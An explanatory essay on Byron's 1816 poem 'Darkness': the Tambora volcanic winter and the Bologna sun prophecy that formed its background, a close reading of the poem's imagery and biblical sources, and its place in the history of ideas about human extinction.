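# Byron's "Darkness" (1816) and the history of thinking about human extinction

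## What was happening in 1816 when Byron wrote the poem?

Lord Byron wrote "Darkness", a poem of 82 lines in blank verse (unrhymed lines of about ten syllables), near Geneva in the summer of 1816. In it the sun goes out, society breaks down and every living thing dies. Byron was twenty-eight and already famous across Europe, and had left England that April after his marriage collapsed. People who study threats to humanity still mention the poem because it is among the earliest well-known works in which humanity ends and nothing follows. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, counts it among the first popular fictional depictions of human extinction (The Conversation, 2019). Later writers have cited it in arguments about nuclear war and climate.

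Human extinction is the permanent end of the human species, with no afterlife, rebirth or successor to make up for it. An apocalypse (from the Greek for "revelation"), in the religious sense, is an end of the world that reveals a divine purpose and leads to judgement or renewal. Moynihan thinks the two ideas contradict each other, because judgement day confirms that the universe is just, while extinction removes everyone to whom justice could matter. An existential risk is a threat that could kill all humans or permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential.

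### Tambora and the weather

On 10 April 1815 Mount Tambora, a volcano on the island of Sumbawa in what is now Indonesia, produced the most explosive eruption in the historical record. Wood, in *1816, The Year without a Summer*, puts the deaths in the region at 90,000. The column of gas and ash rose about 43 kilometres, far into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Most of the ash soon fell, but the sulphur stayed up. According to Redford, in *Enduring Darkness*, the volcano released some 55 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which turned into fine particles of sulphuric acid. The particles were too high for rain to wash out, so they spread into a veil that blocked some of the sunlight. The plume circled the equator within weeks, drifted towards the poles and disturbed the weather for almost three years. Frost, drought or flood ruined the crops, the price of bread and rice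 rose, and people who lived from one harvest to the next went hungry.

Estimates of the cooling vary. *1816, a volcanic winter event during the Little Ice Age* (2020) gives a fall of 0.4 to 0.7 °C in average global temperature, while Wood gives 3 to 6 °F (about 1.7 to 3.3 °C) and Redford 2 to 3 °C. The larger figures are more plausible for a bad summer in the worst-hit regions than for the whole planet. The critic Jonathan Bate collected local figures in a 1996 essay, quoted at length in Thiria-Meulemans's *Planting the Seeds of Post-Apocalyptic Fiction* (2026). Rain fell in Switzerland on 130 of the 183 days from April to September 1816, and July was 4.9 °F (2.7 °C) colder than the 1807–1824 average for that month. London had eighteen wet days that July, up from three the year before, and reached 70 °F once, down from nineteen times.

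The hunger outlasted the summer. Wood reports that mortality in Switzerland was more than 50 per cent higher in 1817 than in 1815, and that villagers ate nettles, cattle fodder and animal carcasses. In the east of England, armed labourers marched on Ely with flags reading "Bread or Blood" and took its magistrates hostage.

Nobody in Europe connected any of this with a volcano. Thiria-Meulemans notes the accidental irony that the lucky people in "Darkness" are those who live beside volcanoes, because they still have light.

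### Sunspots and the Bologna prophecy

Europeans looking for a cause of the cold summer turned to the sun. The sunspots of 1816, darker patches on the sun's surface, were so large that people could see them through coloured glass without a telescope, as Cliff (2018) describes in *1816*. The timing of the spots and the cold was a coincidence, but people had a respectable theory for connecting them. In 1801 William Herschel, the astronomer who discovered Uranus, had compared his sunspot records with grain prices and told the Royal Society that spots and harvests were probably linked.

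A man in Bologna, reportedly an astronomer, whose name is now lost, predicted that the world would end on 18 July. Histories usually describe this Bologna prophecy as a forecast that the sun would go out, but newspapers at the time disagreed about how the world would end. In June *The Times* of London carried an item from Italy reporting that the world would perish by fire and that the authorities had arrested the astronomer. By July the London press was describing a fear of cold. People said the sunspots announced "a general removal of heat from the globe, the extinction of nature".

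Jeffrey Vail's 1997 article on the prophecy and the poem collected stories of the panic. In Ghent, a cavalry regiment sounded its trumpets during a thunderstorm, and much of the town ran out and knelt in the street, thinking they had heard the seventh trumpet of the Book of Revelation. A girl in Bath shouted to her aunt that the world was ending, and the aunt supposedly fell into a coma. Cliff also describes riots in several countries and Austrian troops sent out to control the crowds.

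Newspapers copied such anecdotes from one another, and most are now impossible to check. One, about a suicide, has some support in two private diaries, though both diarists may have got the story from the papers. On 19 July the painter Joseph Farington recorded, in a passage that The Spectator (2006) reprints, that a poor woman disturbed by the "foolish prediction" had hanged herself the week before. John Quincy Adams, then the American minister in London, mentioned a servant's suicide in his diary on the same day and remarked on how full the churches had been.

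### "A very rational end of the world"

Other readers treated the matter as a joke. Moynihan quotes an 1816 newspaper article that listed several natural ways humanity could end, including a freezing globe, rising oceans and a planetary fire. The article said the "probability of such a disaster is daily increasing" and ended, "Here, then, is a very rational end of the world!"

Moynihan does not name the newspaper. The most likely original is *De la fin du monde* ("On the end of the world"), a satire by the French critic Hoffmann (no relation to the German storyteller) that the Paris *Journal des Débats* printed a few days after 18 July. Champion's *La fin du monde et les comètes* (1859) gives extracts. Hoffmann teases his readers for laughing as though they had never been afraid, and promises them that the end is still coming. He says he will rely on scientists and philosophers rather than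 scripture, because scripture carries little weight with a people that has dedicated temples to Reason. In Champion's summary, Hoffmann mocks theories of destruction by water, fire and cooling, the same three as in Moynihan's article.

*Comets and the End of the World*, a chapter of Amédée Guillemin's *The World of Comets* (1877), also includes a passage in which Hoffmann cites the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace on the danger of a comet striking the earth. Laplace had written that the probability is small but "by accumulating during a long series of years" may become very great. His reasoning is sound, because if the chance of a collision in any one year is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one collision in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, the chance over a million years is about 63 per cent. But the danger on any given day stays the same,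 so "daily increasing" looks like a humorist's garbling of Laplace. This makes it more probable that the article Moynihan found is a translation or adaptation of Hoffmann. The evidence is not conclusive, because the closing exclamation appears in neither Champion's extracts nor Guillemin's.

The article parodies scientific predictions of doom, and readers would have understood the joke only if they had heard of such predictions. It is therefore decent evidence that newspaper readers in 1816 knew the idea that natural causes could wipe out humanity, but poor evidence that they worried about it. There is no known link between the article and Byron.

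### Buffon and Cuvier

Much of the theory behind such jokes came from two French naturalists. Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, taught that the earth had begun hot and was steadily cooling, so that ice would one day cover it. Redford traces the theory to his *Théorie de la terre* (1749), but Buffon set it out in full in *Les Époques de la nature* (1778). For the later book, he had timed how long heated iron balls took to cool and scaled the results up to the size of a planet.

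Different layers of rock contain the fossils of different animals, many of which match no living species. From this evidence, Georges Cuvier concluded that whole species had died out in sudden "revolutions" of the globe and that other species had then taken their place. His *Essay on the Theory of the Earth* appeared in English in 1813.

Byron certainly had access to Buffon's theory. Percy Shelley, his companion that summer, called it "sublime but gloomy" in a letter to the novelist Thomas Love Peacock on 22 July. Redford also points to Byron's rough draft of "Darkness", which was icier than the published poem, with "frozen depths" and waves "folded up and frozen". The evidence for Cuvier's influence in 1816 is weaker. Redford calls Byron a devotee of Cuvier, but the acknowledgement by Byron that Thiria-Meulemans quotes comes from his play *Cain*, about five years later. Neither naturalist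 described the poem's central event. In Buffon's theory the earth loses its internal heat while the sun goes on shining, and Cuvier's catastrophes leave a world fit for new animals.

### Writing the poem

Byron was renting the Villa Diodati, a house above Lake Geneva, and living there with his physician, John Polidori. Percy Shelley, Mary Godwin (soon to be Mary Shelley) and her stepsister Claire Clairmont stayed nearby and visited constantly. On 1 June Mary complained in a letter of "an almost perpetual rain" that kept them indoors. The party passed the time with ghost stories, and Mary's grew into *Frankenstein*.

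The exact date of "Darkness" is uncertain. Redford dates it between 21 July and 25 August, while BRANCH, an online history of nineteenth-century Britain, says July. Vincent (2016), in *On this Day*, leaves the date open and explains that July is poorly documented because Polidori had stopped his diary on the 2nd, Mary began hers only on the 21st, and Byron was writing few letters. If Redford is right, Byron began the poem shortly after 18 July, when the disaster it describes had been expected but did not happen.

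Byron reportedly said he wrote the poem at the time of a "celebrated dark day", when "the fowls went to roost at noon" and people lit candles as if at midnight. Wood accepts this and traces the poem to one particular day in July. The remark is weak evidence, because it comes from an anecdote by the painter William Edward West, printed in 1826, two years after Byron's death, and Vincent has found no other trace of such a day. Daily readings from Geneva's botanical garden make a dark day around the date of the prophecy look even less likely. On 17 July it was 10 degrees and raining. On the 18th the afternoon was overcast but reached 16 degrees, and on the 19th the diarist Lady Frances Shelley was complaining of the heat. Auchmann, Brönnimann and colleagues (2012), working from the same records, concluded that the summer's climate was extreme, with months of cold and wet, but that there were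 few days of extreme weather.

The part of the anecdote that still stands is that Byron apparently associated the poem with gloomy weather, as nearly all scholars do. This link is an inference, but a reasonable one, since the first line describes a dream "which was not all a dream". A sunless summer explains the poem's mood and its cold, but it explains less well why Byron put the sun out altogether.

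The prophecy is a much closer match for that, and the idea was circulating where Byron lived. On 19 July the *Gazette de Lausanne* reported on its front page that the sunspots, the cold and the rain had become the subject of every conversation, and that people almost everywhere feared the coming extinction of the sun. The item, which Vincent reproduces, advertised a Paris astronomer named Charles Rouy, who was giving evening demonstrations to calm the public. The journalist Cyrus Redding later recorded a conversation between Shelley and Byron in which Shelley wondered what would follow "if the sun were to be extinguished at this moment", and supposed that the human race would perish "until perhaps only one remained". That is very nearly the plot of "Darkness", and if Redding's account can be trusted, I would not need a dark day to explain the poem.

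Vincent gives the prophecy less weight than the hardship around Geneva. On 16 July the *Gazette de Lausanne* reported snow in the Bernese Alps and cattle slaughtered for want of feed. The next day Shelley told Peacock that the magistrates had banned white bread and that "all ranks of people are in the greatest distress". Byron knew of the shortage, and in September he gave three hundred francs to the pastor of Cologny for the poor. Geneva's emergency grain store and flour price controls prevented a famine, so he had seen scarcity but not mass starvation. Even so, the shortage could help explain something the prophecy doesn't, the long middle stretch of the poem in which people starve and fight over food. On this reading, Vincent's argument and Vail's are compatible, because Byron could have taken the disaster from a rumour about the sun and people's response to it from the state of the country.

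The London publisher John Murray released the poem before the end of 1816 in *The Prisoner of Chillon*, a collection named after a verse tale Byron finished at the lake that summer.

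## What kind of end does the poem describe?

Byron tells the story of "Darkness" almost without a pause. Mazurowski (1977), in *Lord Byron's "Darkness"*, counted only six sentences in the 82 lines, and 38 lines that run on into the next without end punctuation. The verse slows down with the action. Of the run-on lines, 35 fall in the first 65 lines, while people are still rushing about, and three in the last 17, when hardly anything moves.

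### The story in order

The poem opens, "I had a dream, which was not all a dream" (line 1). The sun goes out in line 2, without warning or stated cause. The stars wander "rayless, and pathless", and the earth swings "blind and blackening in the moonless air" (4–5). Morning comes without daylight. People forget their ordinary passions, and all hearts are "chill'd into a selfish prayer for light" (9).

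They burn whatever they can, including thrones, palaces and huts (10–13) and then whole cities, and gather round their blazing homes "to look once more into each other's face" (15). Then they set the forests alight, and hour by hour the trunks collapse until "all was black" (21). MacQueen (2015) notes in *Seeing through the End Time* that the poem's one mention of hope, "a fearful hope" (18), comes just before the forests burn out. In the remaining light, some people weep, some smile with their chins on their fists, and others keep feeding the fires, which Byron calls "their funeral piles" (28).

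The animals change next. Birds flap on the ground with "useless wings" (34), the wildest beasts come "tame and tremulous" (35), and vipers crawl among the crowd, hissing but "stingless", until people kill them for food (37). War, which had stopped "for a moment", starts again (38–39). People buy meals with blood and eat them alone, and "no love was left" (41). Famine spreads, the dead lie unburied, and the starving eat one another: "The meagre by the meagre were devoured" (46).

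Even the dogs attack their masters, with one exception (47–54). This dog guards its master's corpse from birds, beasts and starving men until hunger "clung" (shrivelled) them or other corpses tempt them away. It looks for no food. It licks the dead hand, gets no caress in return, and dies.

Two people survive from "an enormous city", and they are enemies (55–57). They meet at the embers of an altar, where someone had heaped up holy objects "for an unholy usage" (60), presumably as fuel. They scrape the ashes together with skeletal hands and blow until a small flame appears. They see each other by its light, shriek, and die "of their mutual hideousness" (67). Famine has changed them so much that neither recognizes the other.

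The planet is now "Seasonless, herbless, treeless, manless, lifeless" (71), with "manless" fourth of the five adjectives. Rivers, lakes and ocean stand still. Ships without crews lie rotting, and their masts drop piece by piece into waveless water. The tides are dead, the moon "had expired before" (79), the winds have withered and the clouds have gone. Byron writes that Darkness needs no help from them, because "She was the Universe" (82).

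### What kills people

In "Darkness" the sun fails though nobody has done anything to cause it, and people turn on each other afterwards. Thiria-Meulemans points out that this reverses the usual order of a religious story of the end, in which darkness is the penalty for wickedness. In Shakespeare's *Macbeth*, for example, the sky goes dark after the murder of a king, as if "troubled with man's act". In a 1991 essay, Ronald Schroeder drew a similar contrast with Coleridge's *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, where nature becomes cruel only after a sailor has shot a harmless bird.

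Some readers have still found a punishment in the poem. Stevens (2024), in *Apokalyptische Verdunklung der Menschheitsgeschichte in Byrons Darkness (1816)* ("The apocalyptic darkening of human history in Byron's 'Darkness'"), describes an interpretation in which God punishes sinful humanity and finally refuses it heaven. Stevens rejects this as an attempt to restore a link between sin and disaster that Byron had left out. That seems right, because the first thing in the poem that could be called a sin, the "selfish prayer", comes seven lines after the sun has gone out. Mazurowski adds that no deity appears in the poem.

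The darkness corrupts people gradually. At first they crowd together to see one another's faces, and the wars stop. Most of the cruelty begins when they grow hungry. Critics disagree about whom Byron is accusing. Fiona Stafford, whom MacQueen quotes, thinks his target is human nature, since the approach of death makes the people in the poem more selfish instead of uniting them.

Stevens thinks the poem's target is society. In February 1812 Byron gave his first speech in the House of Lords, against a bill to hang workers who smashed textile machines. He described the workers as "meagre with famine, sullen with despair", and the poem uses similar words when people sit "sullenly apart" and the meagre devour the meagre. Stevens concludes that Byron was attacking the followers of Thomas Malthus, the economist who explained mass poverty as a natural result of population outgrowing food. The echo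 is probably real, but it is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the legislators Byron addressed in 1812 could have acted differently, while nobody in the poem could bring back the sun. The dog is better evidence for Stafford's view. It stays loyal even though it is starving like everyone else, so Byron can hardly have meant that hunger leaves a creature no choice.

Cold plays a surprisingly small part in the poem. The earth is "icy" in line 4 and the last two men are "shivering" in line 61, but nobody freezes to death. As far as Byron tells us, people light their fires to see, not to keep warm.

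If the sun actually stopped shining, the earth would cool very quickly. Stevenson, a planetary scientist at Caltech, estimated that the surface temperature would fall below the freezing point of seawater within days to a week, and below 200 kelvin (−73 °C) in about a year. Popular Science's *If The Sun Went Out, How Long Would Life On Earth Survive?* gives almost the same figure, −100 °F, for the end of the first year. According to Live Science's *What would happen to Earth if the sun suddenly vanished?*, the temperature would drop by about 20 °C a day at first, and small ponds might freeze over within a week.

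People can live for weeks without food, so many of Byron's characters would have frozen before they starved. His ships would have been stuck in ice, where wood rots extremely slowly. Byron's rough draft had more ice and was more physically accurate, but in his revision people die of hunger, violence and fright.

The astronomy is loose too. Ask Dr. Universe (2024), a science column from Washington State University, explains that if the sun disappeared, the earth would keep its moon, though nobody could see it. The moon would still raise tides. The other stars would also keep shining, whereas Byron's are "rayless" by line 4. He was describing the end of all light, beginning with the sun's.

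### Apocalypse with the ending cut off

Much of the imagery comes from the Bible. In Matthew 24, Jesus predicts a time when "the love of many shall wax cold", the sun goes dark, the moon gives no light and the wicked gnash their teeth, all of which appear in "Darkness". Catherine Redford, in a 2015 article that Stevens draws on, traces other borrowings to Daniel, Jeremiah and Revelation.

In Matthew, though, the darkened sun signals the coming of the Son of Man, who arrives on the clouds immediately afterwards and whose angels gather up the chosen. Nobody arrives in Byron's poem, and the clouds themselves are gone by line 81.

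In his 1995 article *Envisioning Lastness*, Morton Paley argued that these departures from the Bible matter more than the borrowings. He thinks Byron keeps raising the hope of a renewed world in order to disappoint it. Isaiah promised that nations would beat their swords into ploughshares, that wild animals would live peacefully beside tame ones, and that a small child would play safely over a snake's hole. Revelation promises a thousand years of Christ's reign. In Byron's poem the beasts become gentle and the snakes harmless, but people eat the snakes and the peace lasts only a moment.

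The vipers also have a natural explanation. David Higgins, quoted in Ciompi's *Darkness*, points out that cold-blooded animals would lose their body heat without sunshine and might well crawl in among humans for warmth. He allows that the vipers can be a biblical omen as well. Both readings work, but the natural one makes the scene crueller, because the vipers die from seeking the warmth they need to live.

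Two further parallels support Paley. In Jeremiah 4 the prophet sees the earth "without form, and void", the heavens without light, and no human being anywhere. This is very close to Byron's closing scene, except that God then tells Jeremiah, "yet will I not make a full end", while the end in Byron's poem is complete. In Revelation 21 the new Jerusalem "had no need of the sun", because the glory of God lights it. Byron's last sentence repeats the phrase "had no need" but puts Darkness in God's place. He may not have intended the echo, but he knew his Bible well.

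Redford's article is subtitled *The Failure of Christianity in Byron's "Darkness"*, and the plot offers plenty of evidence for that failure. People pray selfishly, and nothing happens. They use sacred objects only as fuel. The last two people alive see each other by the light of a fire at an altar, and the sight kills them. Alexander Regier, in a 2019 article that Thiria-Meulemans quotes at length, says that the poem "goes beyond the apocalyptic since there is no saving force".

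The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Byron, Lord* warns against making too much of Revelation. It argues that the biblical comparison hides how literally Byron writes about the sun, earth and moon, in terms that owe something to the astronomy and geology of his day. This is a fair description of the opening, but it fits less well with the later parts, where War gluts himself, Famine writes on foreheads and Darkness is a woman. The borrowings from scripture are also too many to be accidental. Byron could have drawn on both sources, giving the catastrophe a natural cause and describing it with biblical imagery.

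In a 1988 book on apocalyptic thinking in Germany, Klaus Vondung wrote of the "kupierte Apokalypse", or "docked apocalypse", from the verb for docking a dog's tail. The old world ends, as in any apocalypse, but no better one follows. Stevens applies the term to "Darkness" and argues that this type of story is therefore much older than Vondung supposed. The term fits the poem well because it explains how Byron could take so much from Revelation and still write about human extinction.

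The first of two possible objections is that the dead world might be the material for another creation. Byron calls it "a chaos of hard clay" (72), and in Genesis God makes the world from chaos and Adam from clay. Byron later used this idea in his play *Cain* (1821), where Lucifer explains that disasters have struck worlds into chaos, and that a chaos "subsiding has struck out a world". But "Darkness" contains no hint of another creation, and Byron spends the ten lines after "hard clay" stopping everything that might set things moving again, including the winds and the tides.

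The other objection is that Byron never denies an afterlife. He says nothing about souls, so a believer could assume that the dead have gone somewhere else. But he borrows heavily from the Christian account of the last days and leaves out the judgement, the resurrection and God. The poem therefore offers very little support for this assumption, and on any ordinary reading the species ends for good.

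### Two last men and a dreamer

Critics used to class "Darkness" with the Last Man literature of the period, the poems and novels about humanity's final survivor. Schroeder objected that the poem has no such character. Its last two human beings die at the same moment.

MacQueen thinks Byron chose two survivors rather than one because two people can still treat each other well or badly, while a lone survivor can only be lonely. The two come from the same city and briefly work together, scraping up the ashes and blowing on the flame. The last human relationship then ends in horror when they see each other.

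It is unclear who is telling the story. The narrator reports that the winds have died and that nothing stirs in the depths of the sea, but nobody is left alive to notice. James Phillips, also quoted in Ciompi, observes that Byron gives this narrator no identity beyond the ability to narrate. The word "I" appears in the first line and never again. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that a Last Man "can only be surmised" from this invisible observer, who must somehow be present in the scene. MacQueen instead places the speaker in space, looking down on the earth, and quotes Timothy Morton's phrase for such a position, an "impossible imaginary vantage point".

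The narrator is probably not present at the end he describes. If he were, the poem would contradict itself, because one mind would have outlived the universe. He also goes on describing ships and falling masts after the flame on the altar, the last light in the poem, has gone out. A survivor would have no light to see them by, but a dreamer could still describe them, because people in dreams often know things they can't perceive. He says that he "had" a dream, so he has woken up, in a world where the sun presumably still rises. He can describe the extinction of humanity because it hasn't happened to him. The same is true of everyone who writes about human extinction, and it doesn't make the event they describe any less complete.

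The dream complicates Regier's argument that Byron gives readers no safe distance in "Darkness". Regier thinks Byron usually lets readers step back and consider what they are looking at. In his reading, nothing frames the line about the meagre eating the meagre, so readers have to imagine themselves among the eaters. A dream is a reassuring frame, though, since people wake from dreams. MacQueen even complains that the speaker is too detached, a spectator with no share in the disaster. Regier's point still holds because Byron introduces the dream in line 1 and never ends it. The poem ends on the word "Universe", without the speaker waking or returning to the lake or the villa.

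### Whether the poem is a forecast

Byron's manuscript title was "A Dream". He may have changed it simply to avoid confusion, since the same volume contained another poem called "The Dream". The new title drew attention away from the dreamer, but in the first line the speaker still says that his dream "was not all a dream". This implies that some of it was true, but Byron doesn't say which part.

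In the Bible, dreams can carry messages from God about the future, and Stevens hears an echo of that tradition in the poem's first line, "I had a dream, which was not all a dream." But Stevens thinks the part that was not a dream was the dark, hungry summer of 1816, which Byron and his readers had already lived through. Marks, in *Into a Silent Universe*, reads the line more generally, as blurring the border between the poet's world and the nightmare. Stevens's explanation is simpler and fits the history better. It also makes the line's claim much smaller, because only the weather and the hunger were real, and Byron invented the end of the world.

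"Darkness" is not a forecast, because it doesn't commit Byron to a prediction that events could test. He gives no date or cause and writes in the past tense, so nothing that happened in 1817 or afterwards could have counted against him. The Bologna prophecy, by contrast, named a day and was clearly wrong once that day passed. Stevens reports Paley's related point about form, that other writers on the subject presented the last days as a prophetic vision of the future and Byron did not.

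The poem is not a warning either. MacQueen uses Kate Rigby's distinction between apocalyptic writing, in which the future is fixed and leads to a glorious new beginning, and prophetic writing, in which people can still change course. "Darkness" fits neither category, because its fixed future brings no new beginning and nothing anyone does could keep the sun alight. MacQueen suggests that the poem's practical use is in showing how badly people might treat each other in a crisis. That part can at least be compared with evidence from real famines and wars, and Byron had seen a shortage first-hand.

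Walter Scott, reviewing the volume for the *Quarterly Review*, read the poem as a fantasy, not a prediction. He complained of its "neglect of precision", compared it with Coleridge's wilder imaginings, and worried that such fantasies were dangerous for a mind like Byron's.

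## Was it the first vision of human extinction?

Works before "Darkness" had already imagined natural causes killing off humanity and told stories about the last people on earth. The poem has a better claim to be the first widely read work in which everyone dies, no god is involved and nothing makes up for the loss. Even that claim needs qualifying, because British readers in 1816 already had a popular book about the last man. Byron's poem also lacks a living world that carries on without us, which many people now expect in a story of extinction.

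### Before 1816

Poets had been describing the end of the sun for at least a century before "Darkness". Thiria-Meulemans, drawing on Redford, lists John Pomfret's "black Days of Universal Doom" (1710), the extinguished sun in Edward Young's *A Poem on the Last Day* (1713) and the "eternal night" in John Ogilvie's *The Day of Judgment* (1753). As the last two titles suggest, the darkness in these poems comes before God's judgment.

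Some prose writers had already imagined human extinction without divine judgment. David Hume wrote in 1754 that man would share the fate of "every animal and vegetable". In the 1780s a Parisian diarist, whom Moynihan quotes in The Conversation without naming, wondered what would happen if the earth drifted away from the sun. The diarist thought the cold of space would "annihilate the human race", leaving a planet with a "barren, depopulated aspect". This is close to the catastrophe Byron described about thirty years later, and more accurate, since people die of the cold. But it is a passing conjecture, with no characters or story.

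Samuel Taylor Coleridge came closer to Byron's wording. In a private notebook in 1811 he pictured the earth "scorched by a close comet and still rolling on", with "cities men-less, channels riverless". Byron is unlikely to have seen the notebook, and he could easily have come up with "manless" independently while listing what a dead planet lacks. Coleridge's earth keeps moving after everyone is dead, which makes it a clearer picture of a world without humans than the end of "Darkness".

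The most serious rival to "Darkness" is *Le Dernier Homme* ("The Last Man"), a French prose epic of 1805 by Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville. In it Adam returns to earth at the end of time and finds the sun's fire "grown dim" and the soil worn out by ages of human use. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a short history of research on existential risk, add that Grainville's humanity dwindles through infertility. An English translation appeared in 1806. The critic Benjamin Morgan, whom Thiria-Meulemans quotes, thinks the book helped to inspire "Darkness", and cites a reviewer who wrote in 1825 that it had been going round the circulating libraries for years. One reviewer's remark proves little about sales, but it weakens the claim that "Darkness" was the first popular fiction about the end of humanity.

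Grainville's ending is religious, however, and Todeschini (2025) describes its framework as "allegorical and theological". Adam is sent to persuade the last man who can father children to give up doing so, because the resurrection of the dead can't begin until the human race has ended. Humanity dies out on earth, but every person who ever lived gets another life. *Le Dernier Homme* is therefore an apocalypse with an unusually detailed account of decline, whereas Byron's poem has no resurrection.

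### After 1816

In Thomas Campbell's poem "The Last Man" (1823), the sun has "a sickly glare" and the earth is wan with age. The speaker stands among the skeletons of people killed by war, plague and famine, and addresses the dying sun. He expects his soul to outlive it, and in the closing lines he defies the darkening universe to shake his trust in God. Campbell, writing seven years after Byron, restored the religious consolation that "Darkness" omits.

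In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague spreads across the world in the last decades of the twenty-first century, until Lionel Verney is alone in Rome, writing a book that nobody will read. By 1826, Shelley's husband and Byron were both dead. She had to account for how anyone that year could be reading Verney's book. *Without Task*, an essay on the novel, explains that she presents it as an ancient prophecy that someone discovers in the early nineteenth century. Byron had solved the same problem in one line by calling his story a dream.

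| Work | Cause of the end | Does God have a part? | Is the loss permanent? | Does nature outlive humanity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grainville, *Le Dernier Homme* (1805) | Ageing earth and sun, infertility | Yes | No, the dead rise | No |
| Coleridge's notebook (1811) | Comet | Not mentioned | Not stated | The planet does, scorched and dry |
| Byron, "Darkness" (1816) | The sun goes out | No | Yes | Only as dead matter |
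| Campbell, "The Last Man" (1823) | Ageing earth and sun, war, plague, famine | Yes | No, the soul survives | Briefly, since the sun is dying |
| Mary Shelley, *The Last Man* (1826) | Plague | Not as the cause | Apparently | Yes |

Of the four finished works in the table, "Darkness" is the earliest in which God plays no part and the loss is permanent. It is also the only one in which everyone dies with no promise of another life. Verney is still alive at the end of Shelley's novel, so extinction is certain but not yet complete. In the FUTURES Podcast interview *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, Moynihan complains that films, too, show last men and ruined civilizations but hardly ever a world that continues after the whole species is gone. He says this is because it is hard to "narrativise the end of all narration". Byron describes such a world in the last fourteen lines of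 his poem, starting from "The world was void".

### Why extinction was hard to think of

Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) explains why it took people so long to write about human extinction. It mainly argues that the idea is new and was "entirely unavailable" for most of human existence. People have always told stories about the end of the world, but most of these were apocalypses. Moynihan distinguishes apocalypse, which gives history a meaning and secures "a sense of an ending", from extinction, which anticipates "the ending of sense".

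An old assumption stood in the way of the idea of human extinction. Moynihan calls it the indestructibility of value, the belief that whatever is valuable and lost in nature will exist again, here or elsewhere. It followed from a principle that philosophers call plenitude, which holds that anything that can exist will exist at some time, so any gap in nature is temporary. In the FUTURES interview, Moynihan gives the example of a plant that the Romans used as a contraceptive and harvested until it disappeared. Roman naturalists recorded the disappearance, but on this principle they could assume that the plant would grow again some day or was already growing somewhere else.

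Educated people reasoned about humanity in the same way well into the eighteenth century. When someone at a dinner party in the 1760s asked the philosopher Denis Diderot whether humans would go extinct, he said yes, but added that the "biped animal who carries the name man" would return after several million years. Even Laplace, who warned that the risk from comets accumulates, was confident that civilization would re-emerge after a collision, according to Moynihan's (2020) *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, a timeline adapted from the book.

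This confidence faded slowly. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach, a French materialist, wrote that if the earth were destroyed our species would irreversibly disappear with it. Fossils then showed that other species had died out. In 1802 the astronomer Wilhelm Olbers proposed that the asteroids between Mars and Jupiter were the wreckage of a planet. This troubled William Godwin, Mary Shelley's father, because it meant that the creator had let part of his creation become "unoccupied". Moynihan thinks a change in philosophy mattered most. Enlightenment thinkers came to see value as something people make through what they do and care about, rather than as part of the structure of the universe. If they were right, nothing outside us guarantees that value will continue after we die out.

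"Darkness" fits this account very well. Believers in plenitude could accept the death of one sun because they thought many other suns had inhabited planets. An astronomer quoted in The Conversation wrote in 1750 that the destruction of our planet might matter no more than births and deaths do on earth. Byron puts out the stars as well, which looked careless as science but means that nothing can begin again elsewhere. He may simply have liked the grandeur of it, but he removed the consolation that many educated readers of the previous century would have turned to.

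Moynihan has said surprisingly little about the poem. In The Conversation, he credits the first popular depictions of human extinction to the whole group at Lake Geneva, including Mary Shelley, whose *Frankenstein* (1818) raises the danger that a race of manufactured creatures might wipe out our own. The timeline says that human extinction entered popular fiction in the 1810s and that the effects of Tambora provoked "visions of biosphere collapse", but it names neither Byron nor "Darkness". *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, the Hear This Idea podcast's summary of the book and of an interview with him, has one sentence on the poem, which says that Byron imagines a time after humans and "in some sense" prefigures the last-man genre. That is fair for English literature, but Grainville's book appeared eleven years before the poem.

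In the timeline, Moynihan calls Mary Shelley's novel the "first proper depiction" of a catastrophe in which other living things carry on after humanity, so that "our end is not the end of the world". This doesn't contradict his earlier essay, which was about who first told a wide public that humanity could end.

"Darkness" mostly fails the second standard. The rotting ships outlast the last two people for a while, but nothing living does. A reader could conclude that the universe had no reason to exist without an audience, which is the flattering idea that Moynihan thinks people had to give up. The two standards conflict. Byron made the loss complete by putting out every star, but this also destroyed the universe that would have continued without us and shown how little we matter.

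Extinction also doesn't require nature to continue. If every human being died and the oceans boiled away the same afternoon, the species would be just as extinct. Shelley may not have been first, either. The Italian poet Giacomo Leopardi wrote a comic dialogue about a world from which people have vanished in 1824, two years before Shelley's novel came out, though his wasn't published until 1827, after hers. In a passage that Hear This Idea quotes, "they are all gone" and the earth doesn't feel that anything is missing, while the rivers are not tired of flowing.

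### Imagining it and believing it

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of the same subject, dates the decisive change to the 1850s. *Human Extinction* (Torres, 2024) traces the idea from the earliest Greek philosophers through a series of "existential moods". Torres's shorter account in Salon, *We're all gonna die!* (2023), distinguishes extinction in a weak sense, which is temporary, from extinction in a strong sense, which is permanent. Xenophanes, a Greek philosopher born around 570 BC, had seen reports of fossil sea creatures found on dry land and concluded that floods periodically wipe out humanity. He thought people always came back, so he believed only in weak extinction. Christianity then made even weak extinction hard to accept, since a species made up of immortal souls can't die out.

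Torres argues that before people could fear the strong kind, religion had to lose influence, so that permanent extinction became conceivable, and scientists had to find something that could actually cause it. Torres uses unicorns to show that something can be conceivable without being credible, since no law of biology rules them out but nobody expects to ride one. The first credible cause of extinction was the second law of thermodynamics, from which physicists in the 1850s concluded that the sun would burn out and the universe would end in heat death, a final state with no energy left to sustain life. Torres dismisses earlier scenarios as "hardly more than hand-waving", including the fear of 1816 that sunspots would blot out the sun.

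The later turning points in Torres's history are the hydrogen-bomb tests of the mid-1950s, the discovery between 1980 and about 1990 that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and the present sense that this century will be more dangerous than the last. "Darkness", written in 1816, predates them all. Yet Beard and Torres name Byron first when they give examples of the earliest thinking about human extinction "in a naturalistic sense", and they describe the poem's lifeless earth. This is consistent with Torres's history because Byron could imagine the sun going out without having any reason to think it would, and the poem offers no such reason.

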